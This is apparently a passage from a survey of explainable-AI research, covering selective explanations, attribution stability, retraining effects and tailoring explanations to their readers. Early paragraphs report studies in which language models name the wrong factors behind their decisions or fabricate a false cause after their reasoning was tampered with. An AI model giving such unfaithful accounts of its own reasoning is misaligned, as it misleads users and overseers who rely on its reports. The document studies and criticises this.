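People usually mention only one or two causes when they explain something, and language models learn from human writing. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three raters examine GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions, and 137 of the answers contained explanations. Selective explanations, which leave out some of the causes, were common, though the paper gives their number as 61 in one place and 79 in another. They were rare for mathematics, where a model can often write out every step. Kunz and Kuhlmann think selectivity is often necessary, but warn that leaving out a biased factor can make a biased model look fair.

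Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether newer models select the right factors. Eight models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families matched 100 invented clients to financial advisers and named the three of 18 client features that they said had most influenced each choice. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and recorded how often the recommendation changed. In 57.6% of responses, an unnamed feature had a stronger effect than at least one of the three named. These explanations are wrong as well as incomplete, because the models presented their lists as the top three.

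The comparison is harsh because it sets the strongest of 15 unnamed features against the weakest of three named ones, and each score rests on only three trials, so chance alone will produce some failures. When the models rated the risk of prompts that contained only three or four risky elements, the figure was 25.8%, but they also had much less to leave out. Even then, the models cited attempts to bypass safety rules most often, although openly harmful requests affected their ratings more.

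A model can also give a false cause for its answer, which is worse than omitting the real one. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning that led the models to leave an expected item out of an answer, such as Albert Einstein in a question about the 20th century. The paper distinguishes explanations that disclose the inserted reason from those that fabricate another, such as that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century. A vague reply about "multiple factors and preferences" withholds the cause without giving the reader a false one.

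More reasoning before the answer may reduce omissions. Pawar and colleagues also measured how often each feature was enough to reproduce the recommendation when they masked the client's other features. By that standard, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger feature in 76% of its adviser explanations without reasoning and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the features it named did not improve steadily with more reasoning.

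## Stability under small changes and retraining

A notice that names only the two most important features is only as reliable as the order of the features. That order can change when the applicant earns slightly more, when the lender runs the explanation software again, or when the lender retrains the model. Researchers therefore ask for stability in three senses:

- Continuity: similar inputs to one model get similar explanations.
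- Consistency: repeated runs on the same model and input give the same explanation.
- Stability under retraining: equally good models trained on the same data get similar explanations.

Consistency is the easiest to check and improve. It can fail when an explanation method draws random samples, as KernelSHAP does. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on breast cancer data. They called a pair of features unstable if its order of importance flipped more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 11% were unstable with samples of 50 cases, and 4% with samples of 200. But when they trained 20 different networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. More computing removes much of the sampling noise but does not reduce the differences between models.

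### Measuring continuity

The best-known measure of continuity comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. If E(x) is the list of attributions for input x, they look for the nearby input x′ that gives the largest value of

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result, called the local Lipschitz estimate, is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input.

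At the toy lender, an income of 40,000 has an attribution of −2 and an income of 41,000 has one of −1.8. The attribution changes by 0.2 and the income by 0.1 (in tens of thousands), so the ratio of the change in attribution to the change in income is 2. The formula is linear, so the ratio is 2 for every other change in income. If another lender uses the same formula but deducts 3 more points from anyone who earns less than 40,000, an income of 39,900 has an attribution of −5.02. Compared with an income of 40,000, the ratio is 3.02/0.01 = 302. As the lower income approaches 40,000, the ratio grows without limit.

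Subhash and colleagues compare the Lipschitz estimate with several alternatives. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation, without dividing by the change in the input. For incomes within 1,000 of 40,000, it is 3.2 at the second lender. It is easier to interpret, but a gradual change of 3.2 would give the same result as a sudden one. Average-sensitivity is the mean change over random nearby inputs. It is easy to estimate and a few extreme cases don't dominate it, but for the same reason it can hide them. A relative version uses percentage changes, so people can compare methods whose attributions have different scales. The Lipschitz estimate has no natural pass mark, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods.

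Tiny changes make little sense for some data, such as records made up of categories. So for records of criminal defendants, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared each case only with similar cases in the test data.

In one study, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. The researchers altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that people could hardly see the change. The model's probability for the correct breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the heatmap explaining the prediction looked very different. Methods that alter the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than methods based on gradients.

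Subhash and colleagues give two reasons why explanations should be stable under small changes. People tend to assume that an explanation also applies to cases that look similar. And someone could imperceptibly alter a medical scan so that the heatmap points away from a tumour while the diagnosis stays the same.

### Whether an unstable model should have stable explanations

The second lender's attributions jump at 40,000 because its scores do. An explanation that still gave income an attribution of −2 at 39,900 would have an excellent continuity score but would be false. Subhash and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation of a quickly changing model may have to change quickly too, and that a strict limit on change would suppress even differences that alter the decision. They recommend making explanations only as stable as fidelity allows.

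An explanation can be accurate even if it changes when the output doesn't. A gradient describes the slope of the output, and the slope can differ a lot between two inputs that give the same output. In the bull mastiff example, both heatmaps may have been accurate about the slope at their own image, but they would still mislead anyone who took them to show which parts of the picture the model generally relies on.

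Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the explanation's purpose. They imagine an image classifier that always relies on the object in the picture and, for some pictures, also on background noise. A developer looking for faults needs an explanation that includes the noise. Someone who wants to understand the objects themselves needs one that leaves it out, and that explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

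Averaging is a common way to get more stable explanations. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients for many randomly altered copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz ratio cannot exceed the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the typical size of the alterations. If the steepest gradient is 10, the limit is 50 for σ = 0.1 and 10 for σ = 0.5. Explanations of a steep model can therefore still change quickly, and raising σ to lower the limit makes them describe a wider neighbourhood of the input. Even so, Subhash and colleagues cite evidence that averaging can improve both stability and fidelity. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) instead trains networks to produce stable explanations along with their outputs.

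### Equally good models that rely on different features

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network. Different seeds can produce models that are equally accurate but work differently. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of this randomness. They trained sets of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. Within each set, they varied either the starting weights, the order of the training data, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), or all three. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they measured the overlap between the networks' most important features. If two networks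 share three of their top five features, the overlap is 0.6.

On tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap, while on images the source of randomness mattered less. Having more good models did not necessarily mean more disagreement. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights produced fewer networks with near-best accuracy than varying the data order or dropout did, but those networks often disagreed more in their predictions. Apicella and colleagues warn that different attributions do not prove different internal mechanisms.

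Correlated features can easily produce such conflicts. Suppose a lender measures salary and bonus on a scale from 0 to 10, and the two numbers are nearly equal for every applicant. Model A computes 2 × salary + bonus, and model B computes salary + 2 × bonus. Their scores are nearly identical, so the data give the lender no reason to prefer either model. But the more important feature is salary in A and bonus in B.

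### No ranking is faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance, for instance by the average size of their SHAP values. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first is more important in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for all models.
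- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total.

If two features have opposite orders of importance in two models, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to both models. Suppose salary matters more than bonus in model A, and bonus matters more in model B. A complete ranking must place one above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. If it places salary first, it is not faithful to B, and if it places bonus first, it is not faithful to A.

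The theorem by Caraker and colleagues depends almost entirely on its premise that good models conflict, and they acknowledge that a fixed ranking obviously can't agree with models that contradict each other. They present the theorem as a result about correlated features, but the features also have to be similarly important for models to conflict. The flip rates in their own tests (how often retraining reverses the order of a pair of features) show this. The highest possible flip rate is about 50%.

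| Data | Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Breast cancer | Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Artificial credit data | Credit score, years of employment | 0.92 | 12% |
| Artificial credit data | Income, debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Artificial credit data | Income, credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

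It is less clear how much the features' true effects must differ to prevent flips. In one test with a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate was still 48% when the true effects differed by 0.2. Another test with the same correlation and difference had no flips.

A computer has verified every step of the proofs using the language Lean. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real models satisfy those assumptions. The theorem assumes only that the models conflict. The claim that retraining works like a coin flip also requires the two features to be interchangeable, both in the data and in the training procedure.

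Another result predicts how far one of two correlated features will dominate the other in boosted trees, which are models made of many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The formula rests on several assumptions about how trees choose features. For a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that trees will use the dominant feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but in experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

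### Accepting flips or reporting ties

A lender can keep the ranking from its own model, which is faithful and complete, and accept that the ranking may change with the next training run. Or it can train many models, average each feature's importance across them, and report a tie where the averages are too close to separate. This sacrifices completeness for stability. On artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%.

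The number of models needed depends on the pair. If Δ is the average difference in importance between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, then keeping flips below 5% takes about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. For the worst perimeter and worst area of breast tumours, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. With averages over 25 models, this pair still flipped 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50 models, but they had trained only 50 for this test, which is enough for just one average. Their formula implies a flip rate of about 14%.

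An averaged explanation also describes models of this kind in general rather than the one that made the decision. If model A refused an applicant, salary counted twice as much as bonus in that decision, so it would be false to say that the two were equally important, even if that is true on average across such models. Caraker and colleagues recommend showing developers the deployed model's own attributions, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. That seems right for applicants too.

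Caraker and colleagues say there is no third option, but their claim doesn't cover outputs such as probabilities. A lender could describe both the decision and its dependence on chance by reporting that salary was the more important feature in the model it used and in 60% of the models it trained for comparison.

### How common the problem is

To find out how often rankings flip in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 of the datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 (68%), at least one such pair was unstable, meaning that at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. The share of datasets with an unstable pair was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

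They call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss unstable pairs. The paper gives the chance of detecting one as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. According to its table, the 32% applies to a pair that flips 10% of the time and the 60% to a pair that flips 15% of the time.

But pairs can also be wrongly classed as unstable. A pair that flips only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable, and one such false alarm is enough to count the whole dataset as unstable. With 50 independent pairs like this, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98%. The survey is good evidence that some flipping is common, but it does not establish a lower bound.

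### A main reason that depends on the seed

Caraker and colleagues also simulated a lender with 10,000 applications. Five of its eight features were correlated forms of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. They trained 25 models, and 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants got different main reasons from different models. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. For 71.8% of refused applicants, the top two reasons varied between models.

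When a lender retrains its model, the reasons it gives for refusing an applicant can change. Someone refused in January because of a low salary might work more hours, apply again after the retraining, and be refused again, this time mainly because of their bonus. Both explanations could be accurate, since each describes the model in use at the time, but the applicant would be wrong to take either as a lasting fact about what the lender wants.

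These figures come from a simulation designed to contain many interchangeable features, and real loan data can look very different. Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features in 32,581 loans from the company Lending Club, and none of the pairs was unstable. They also describe the ranking of income against debt-to-income ratio as a coin flip, although it flipped only 8% of the time in their artificial credit data. A lender can check whether its own rankings are stable by training a handful of models and comparing them. If salary and bonus keep swapping places, the notice could name them together as income.

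### Disagreement between explanation methods

Explanations can also conflict when the model and the input stay the same but the explanation method changes. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into such conflicts in their daily work. The paper calls for evaluation measures that practitioners could use to decide which explanation to rely on.

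Better measures will help if one method is wrong, but often the methods are designed to answer different questions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, for example, can divide the same total differently, and both are correct by their own definitions. The user then has to decide which question matters. The interventions on a language model showed that agreement between methods is weak evidence of fidelity, so taking a vote among them would not help.

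*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and lets developers control how much disagreement remains. This can be useful if the resulting models are easier to describe. But it changes the model without settling which explanation of the original model was right, and two methods can agree on a misleading answer.

Switching explanation methods doesn't solve the retraining problem either. On the breast cancer data, 41% of feature pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when someone shuffles a feature's values.

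### When the data change

Lenders retrain their models because conditions change, for instance when salaries rise or a recession makes missed payments more common. Concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates the data, can make a model's explanations outdated along with its predictions. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, points out that most explanation methods assume a fixed model and fixed data, and that existing measures assess explanations only at single points in time. Under drift, stability is not always desirable, because an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does.

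Stefanowski describes measures that compare explanations from before and after a change. Some track how far prototypes, typical cases that represent a model's decisions, have moved. Others use group counterfactuals, each a list of changes that would reverse the decision for a whole group of similar people. They compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists contain the same changes in the same proportions.

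Suppose a group of refused applicants needs 10,000 more in income. This change is (1, 0), with income in tens of thousands listed first and missed payments second. If they also need one fewer missed payment after retraining, the change becomes (1, −1), and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.71. But if the lender only raises its threshold from 10 to 12, applicants with a score of 8 need 20,000 more. The change becomes (2, 0), and the similarity is 1 even though the requirement has doubled. Anyone who uses this measure should therefore also compare the sizes of the changes.

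Retraining alone can change an explanation, so a changed explanation does not prove drift. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on artificial data with correlated features, adding a little noise each time. The correlation between the new and original feature rankings fell from 1 to 0.18 by round 31 and was 0.42 at the end. If salary and bonus swap places in a lender's ranking between January and June, the lender should first train several models on the January data to check whether the order already varies between them.

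## Fitting the explanation to the person who receives it

"You lost 3 points for the missed payment" is true of the toy lender's refusal, and would remain true after any retraining that left the formula unchanged. It tells an applicant who had forgotten the payment something new, but not an applicant who already knows the formula and the record. A regulator who suspects the lender of disadvantaging young people needs a different statement. Besides the explanation and the model, situatedness therefore depends on what the explainee knows, which question they have in mind, what they are trying to do, and how much time they have.

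### Knowledge, contrast, task and time

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to one another. Three of his conclusions bear on how to fit an explanation to its recipient. People ask contrastive questions, wanting to know why one thing happened rather than another. When they explain an event, they select one or two of its many causes. Explaining is also social, because the explainer passes on knowledge, often in conversation, and chooses what to mention based on what the other person seems to believe.

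People often leave the contrast unspoken, but it can determine the answer. The toy lender's applicant (aged 30, income 40,000, one missed payment, score 8) might have any of these comparisons in mind:

| The lender refused me, but it approved | Score | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| me a year ago, with the same income and no missed payment | 10.9 | The missed payment |
| a colleague of my age who has also missed a payment and earns 50,000 | 10 | Income |
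| a neighbour of 50 with my income and one missed payment | 10 | Age |

All three answers are true of the same refusal. In a feature attribution, the applicant is compared with a reference input. Software often uses an average over the data by default, and this setting then determines which question the applicant gets an answer to.

The right explanation depends on the recipient's task, because people do different things with the same information. The mammogram heatmap was little use to the radiologist but could help an engineer. It also depends on how much time the recipient has. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Situated Natural Language Explanations*, imagine an online shop that recommends a helmet to people who searched for a bicycle. A customer in a hurry only needs to hear that a helmet makes cycling safer, while a careful customer may want to know that Californian rules require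 riders under 18 to wear one and recommend it for everyone else.

### Explanations relative to what a person considers possible

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, made the dependence on prior knowledge part of a formal definition. They describe a situation with variables and with equations for how the variables influence one another. A context fixes the background factors, and with them the value of every variable. The person who wants an explanation doesn't know which context is the real one, so the definition uses the set K of all contexts that this person considers possible. A statement explains an event relative to K if it meets four conditions:

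- EX1: The event happens in every context in K. The person knows that it happened and only wonders why.
- EX2: In every context in K where the statement is true, it is a sufficient cause of the event.
- EX3: No part of the statement would meet EX2 by itself.
- EX4: The statement is false in at least one context in K and true in at least one other. The person doesn't know it yet, but doesn't rule it out either.

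Here, a statement is roughly a "sufficient cause" of an event if the statement is true, the event happened, and one can hold some other variables at chosen values so that the event happens when the statement is true and doesn't happen when it is false. Halpern and Pearl need to be able to choose these values for cases such as two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match would burn it down. Removing one match changes nothing, as with the applicant who had two sufficient grounds for refusal. But if we suppose that the second match was never dropped, the forest burns only if the first one is, so the first match counts as a cause.

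Their main example comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Someone sees that Victoria is tanned and wonders why. She may have taken a holiday in the Canary Islands, it may have been sunny there, and she may have visited a tanning salon. If a sunny holiday or a salon visit always produces a tan, and nothing else does, five contexts are possible:

| | Holiday | Sun | Salon | Did the holiday cause the tan? |
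|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No, the salon did |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | There was no holiday |
| E | No | No | Yes | There was no holiday |

"She went to the Canary Islands" fails EX2 because of context C. "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" meets all four conditions. Halpern and Pearl call the second explanation the only complete one, although a visit to the salon would also meet the conditions under these assumptions.

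Most people would happily accept the holiday as an explanation without asking about the weather. Halpern and Pearl therefore also define partial explanations, and measure how good they are:

goodness = P(the statement is a cause of the event | the statement is true)

where the probability already takes into account that the event happened. If there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given that Victoria is tanned and went to the islands, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

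The right explanation depends on what the listener already knows. A friend who knows that it was sunny can rule out C and E. In the remaining contexts, the holiday caused the tan whenever it took place, so "she went to the Canary Islands" is a full explanation. A colleague who knows about the holiday but not the weather can rule out D and E. For the colleague, the same sentence fails EX4, and the full explanation is "it was sunny there".

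An explanation can score high on goodness and still be useless. If someone is almost certain that there was oxygen in the forest, "there was oxygen" is an excellent partial explanation of the fire. Halpern and Pearl separate such answers from useful ones by explanatory power, which is the probability, judged before the event was known, that it would happen because of the stated cause. Oxygen has very little explanatory power for a forest fire, while a dropped match has a lot. A falling barometer has none for rain because it never causes rain. More detailed explanations tend to have more power but are less likely to be true, and Halpern and Pearl give no rule for balancing the two.

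Sometimes the person needs to learn a causal connection rather than a fact. In another of Gärdenfors's examples, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos fibres cause lung cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear about the job. Halpern and Pearl's general definition covers both cases by letting an explanation consist of causal information together with facts.

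The definition is precise about what an explanation should supply, but a lender would have trouble applying it because the lender has no list of what each applicant considers possible. The list would also be long, since three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations and thirty have more than a billion.

### Changing the person's model until the plan makes sense

Researchers in automated planning, where a program chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, have a related approach called model reconciliation. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, present explanations as a way to reconcile a person's mental model of a system with the system's own model. A plan can be the best one in the system's model and look foolish in the person's. An explanation then consists of corrections that bring the person's model closer to the system's, and it can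 have three properties:

- It is complete if the plan is the best one available in the corrected model. (This is unrelated to how much of the system's reasoning the explanation covers.)
- It is minimal if no smaller set of corrections would be complete.
- It is monotonic if the plan remains the best one whichever of the remaining corrections the person learns later.

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine to a ward by a ramp, which takes 5 minutes. A nurse wonders why it didn't use the corridor. In the nurse's model, the corridor takes 3 minutes, 1 for the distance and 2 for a slow door. The robot's model differs in three ways: someone has repaired the door (2 minutes less), visitors crowd the corridor at this hour (3 minutes more), and there is a new checkpoint (3 minutes more). In the robot's model, the corridor therefore takes 7 minutes.

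| Corrections the nurse hears | Corridor in the nurse's model | Is the ramp the best route? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 minutes | No |
| Crowd | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Crowd, door | 4 minutes | No |
| Crowd, checkpoint | 9 minutes | Yes |
| Crowd, checkpoint, door | 7 minutes | Yes |

An explanation that mentions only the crowd is complete and minimal. It isn't monotonic, because the ramp looks wrong again as soon as the nurse hears that the door works. The smallest monotonic explanation mentions both the crowd and the checkpoint. A visitor who sees the robot once needs only the minimal explanation, but a nurse who works with it every day will probably find out about the door, so the monotonic one is better for the nurse.

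The idea also applies to the lender. An applicant who thinks that a missed payment lowers the score by 1 point instead of 3 expects a score of 8 − 1 + 3 = 10 and an approval. Correcting that one number is enough to make the refusal understandable. This applicant doesn't need to be told the other two numbers in the formula.

Every correction in the shorter explanations is true, but neither explanation gives the nurse the corridor's true time of 7 minutes. They are designed to make the plan look right, and someone could make a bad plan look right in the same way, by choosing what to leave out. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss how systems that model people's beliefs could also lie to them. The method also depends on a good guess about the person's model. If the nurse already knew about the crowd and preferred the corridor for a different reason, the minimal explanation would not address that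 reason.

Explaining a learned model also raises a problem of vocabulary. The corrections to the nurse's model use words the nurse knows, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that many modern systems develop internal representations that don't translate directly into human terms.

### What experts and users say they need

Formal definitions leave open which properties matter most for which task. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investment experience to imagine using explanations for particular tasks. The experts considered one of five applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis, and the workers considered an investment adviser. Everyone rated the importance of 12 criteria for each task from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the averages for both groups together:

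| Criterion | Judging what a system can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Completeness (covers all components, or many cases) | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Actionability | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Tailored to the person's needs and preferences | 3.94 | 3.58 | 2.87 |
| Agrees with what the person knows | 3.69 | 3.43 | 3.27 |

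Priorities differed significantly between tasks, but the experts' ratings didn't differ significantly between applications. Two auditors, one checking a loan model and the other a medical model, may therefore need more similar explanations than an auditor and a doctor who use the same medical model. One expert said completeness mattered little for individual decisions, where it was more important to know how certain the system was. Both groups also gave high ratings to openness about uncertainty and about an explanation's limits, which few existing methods provide.

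Experts and users disagreed most visibly about tailoring. Users rated adjusting a system to one's own needs at 4.09, while experts rated it at only 2.94. Experts valued being able to ask follow-up questions more than users did. Liao and colleagues suggest that users would rather get a suitable explanation straight away than have to ask for one.

Both groups ranked agreement with prior knowledge tenth out of twelve overall. This is weak evidence against making it a goal, since people may not know, or may not admit, how much they like to have their views confirmed. The whole survey records opinions about imagined situations, and Liao and colleagues warn against taking the numbers too literally.

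Their suggestion that developers could use the ratings as weights needs care. Suppose a developer scores explanations for auditors from 0 to 1 on each criterion. One explanation is completely false but easy to understand, actionable and well tailored, so its weighted score is 3.60 + 3.34 + 2.87 = 9.81. Another is faithful and complete but has none of those three qualities, so it scores 4.66 + 4.28 = 8.94. If they tie on everything else, the false explanation scores higher, although the same people rated fidelity the most important criterion for an audit. A minimum standard for fidelity would prevent this.

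### Explanations designed for their readers

Language models have made it easy to write a different explanation for every reader. Zhu and colleagues tested whether models adapt their explanations when told about the reader. They took 1,000 common-sense questions with their answers and asked several models, including GPT-3.5, to explain each answer to a busy reader and to a reader who wanted detail. They wrote 68 versions of the instructions, grouped into eight styles, and compared the results on eight automatic scores.

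GPT-3.5 adapted reliably, and its two kinds of explanation differed significantly in length under all eight styles of instruction. For the much smaller models, they differed significantly under two styles with Pythia-2.8B and none with Llama2-7B. The detailed explanations were longer and used a less varied vocabulary. They also used more abstract words, which Zhu and colleagues hadn't expected.

The instructions described busy and detail-oriented readers, but no such people read the texts, and another language model judged how convincing the explanations were. The experiment shows that a model can change its style on request, which is no longer surprising, but it does not show that the change helps anyone. In their discussion, Zhu and colleagues usefully point out that there may be several correct routes to a decision and that a suitable explanation emphasises the one that fits the audience,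 so tailoring should add to the requirement of fidelity, not replace it.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten online shoppers, all with university degrees, about how they recognise fake product reviews. The shoppers trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses, and distrusted long descriptions, contradictions and repeated urging to buy. The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT to classify reviews as real or fake, and it explained its decisions in the shoppers' terms.

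They compared these explanations with a common alternative that highlights the words with the most influence on a classifier. Each of 166 participants saw both kinds of explanation for six reviews and said which was better in various respects. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), the averages were:

| Quality | Average |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
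| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

People clearly preferred the written explanations, but it is hard to tell why, because the comparison changed the format and the content together. There was no third group of explanations written without using the interviews, so we can't tell how much the shoppers' cues contributed. The six results are also less independent than they look. Satisfaction and ease of understanding had a correlation of 0.99, which suggests that participants were mostly expressing one general preference.

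More importantly, the two explanations described different models. ChatGPT explained its own verdicts, while the highlighting came from a separate classifier. Naveed and colleagues didn't measure the fidelity of either, and they designed the instructions to follow people's reasoning rather than the classifier's. ChatGPT also classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict, and the study didn't measure whether they became better at spotting fakes.

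In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) redesigned a language model's written reasoning to make it easier for people to check, and measured how well they judged the model's answers. The new format divides a solution into steps, each containing all the information needed to verify it. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier steps it relies on, and correct a step they think is wrong. The format is designed for the task of checking but is the same for everyone, so it isn't fitted to the individual reader.

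Eighty people checked four solutions to math word problems, two correct and two incorrect. About half saw the new format and the rest saw ordinary written reasoning.

| Measure | New format (37 people) | Ordinary reasoning (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
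| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 | 24 |

Only the differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant. Neither group did very well, since someone who called every solution correct would have been right half the time. The group with the new format did slightly worse, perhaps by chance. The new format made the reasoning about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out its benefits.

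These results make it risky to rely on ratings like those in the fake-review study, because people can find an explanation easier and more useful without getting any better at the task it was meant to support.

### When people do not want an explanation

All of these designs assume that someone will read the explanation. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) cite research showing that people often ignore explanations from AI systems, much as they skip privacy policies. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that this is normal. They draw on a theory by the psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which holds that people may seek information, avoid it or be indifferent to it, depending on whether they expect it to help them act, how they expect it to make them feel, and whether they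 expect it to improve their understanding.

People often misjudge how much explanation they need. Someone who trusts a system because it is usually right sees no reason to read how it reached a result. Someone who has used an assistant for weeks may feel sure of how it works and skip the explanation that would have corrected a mistaken belief. A person planning their finances may avoid a section headed "limitations" because it would make them anxious. Other people ask for too much. A user may repeatedly question a forecasting system about an unfavorable forecast, as if understanding it would let them change the outcome.

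Beretta and Rinzivillo conclude that designers should consider what users will want to know, as well as what they should know. Their position paper has no new data, but they identify a real gap in studies that pay people to read explanations. Designing for what users want to know is also difficult, because the people who most need an explanation may be the least inclined to look for it. A refused applicant who is sure the bank dislikes young people has little motive to read about a missed payment.

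Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty propose treating the person who receives an explanation as a learner. A teacher builds on what a student already knows and sometimes makes the student work. They want explanations to prompt further thought, but would reserve demanding ones for cases where the effort is worthwhile. In other cases, they suggest it may be enough to describe a system's limits or let people try different inputs. They also warn that explanations can support learning without satisfying people, which is another reason not to judge tailored explanations by satisfaction alone.

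### Agreement with what people already believe

Tailoring can easily turn into telling people what they already believe. The fake-review study came close to this by design, because ChatGPT was instructed to explain verdicts with cues that shoppers already trusted. Some of those cues are unreliable, as the shoppers noticed. One shopper had believed that fake reviews are long and polished, but changed their mind after seeing the correct answers. An explanation that called a review fake because it was too polished would have reinforced that mistaken belief.

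Such explanations can also hide faults in the model. If someone had translated the wolf classifier's reliance on snow into reasons its users found natural, those users would have had no warning of the fault. Confirmation bias makes this worse because people who agree with a recommendation tend to read the reasons in its favour and skip the caveats.

Naveed and colleagues argue that fidelity to the model is "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for effective sense-making", but they also warn against fluent explanations that have no basis in what the model did.

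An explanation can start from a person's beliefs without agreeing with them. Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition excludes anything the person already knows, and model reconciliation works by changing what the person believes. Both use the person's beliefs to find out what is missing. However, Halpern and Pearl's four conditions don't guarantee that an explanation is true. If Victoria never left home, "she had a sunny holiday in the Canary Islands" meets all four for anyone who considers it possible. Halpern and Pearl note that one can add the requirement that the explanation be true in the actual world. For explanations of a learned model, the corresponding requirement is fidelity.

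Naveed and colleagues likewise propose two separate standards for future work. An explanation has model-fit if it makes the system's decision procedure understandable and open to checking, and world-fit if it connects the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess. They recommend testing model-fit with stress tests of whether the explanation is consistent with the model, and world-fit with tasks that check whether people can tell why the evidence supports the decision and object when it doesn't.

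In one of their examples, ChatGPT called a toy review fake and gave as one reason that the reviewer described the toy as both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. To test whether this explanation is true to the model, a researcher could rewrite the review to mention only one child and see whether ChatGPT becomes less inclined to call it fake. To test whether such explanations are useful, the researcher could ask people to judge reviews with and without them, including some reviews that ChatGPT gets wrong.

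The second test has to count correct judgements. If it only measured whether people recognised the evidence, the explanation "this review is suspiciously long" would pass with most of the shoppers, even if long reviews were no more likely to be fake.

The two results should also stay separate, because they point to problems that need different fixes. If an explanation is true but doesn't help, the designer can look for another true statement that answers the reader's question, as with the three contrasts for the loan. Rewording a false explanation will only make it more convincing.

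## Reasons that people can act on and contest

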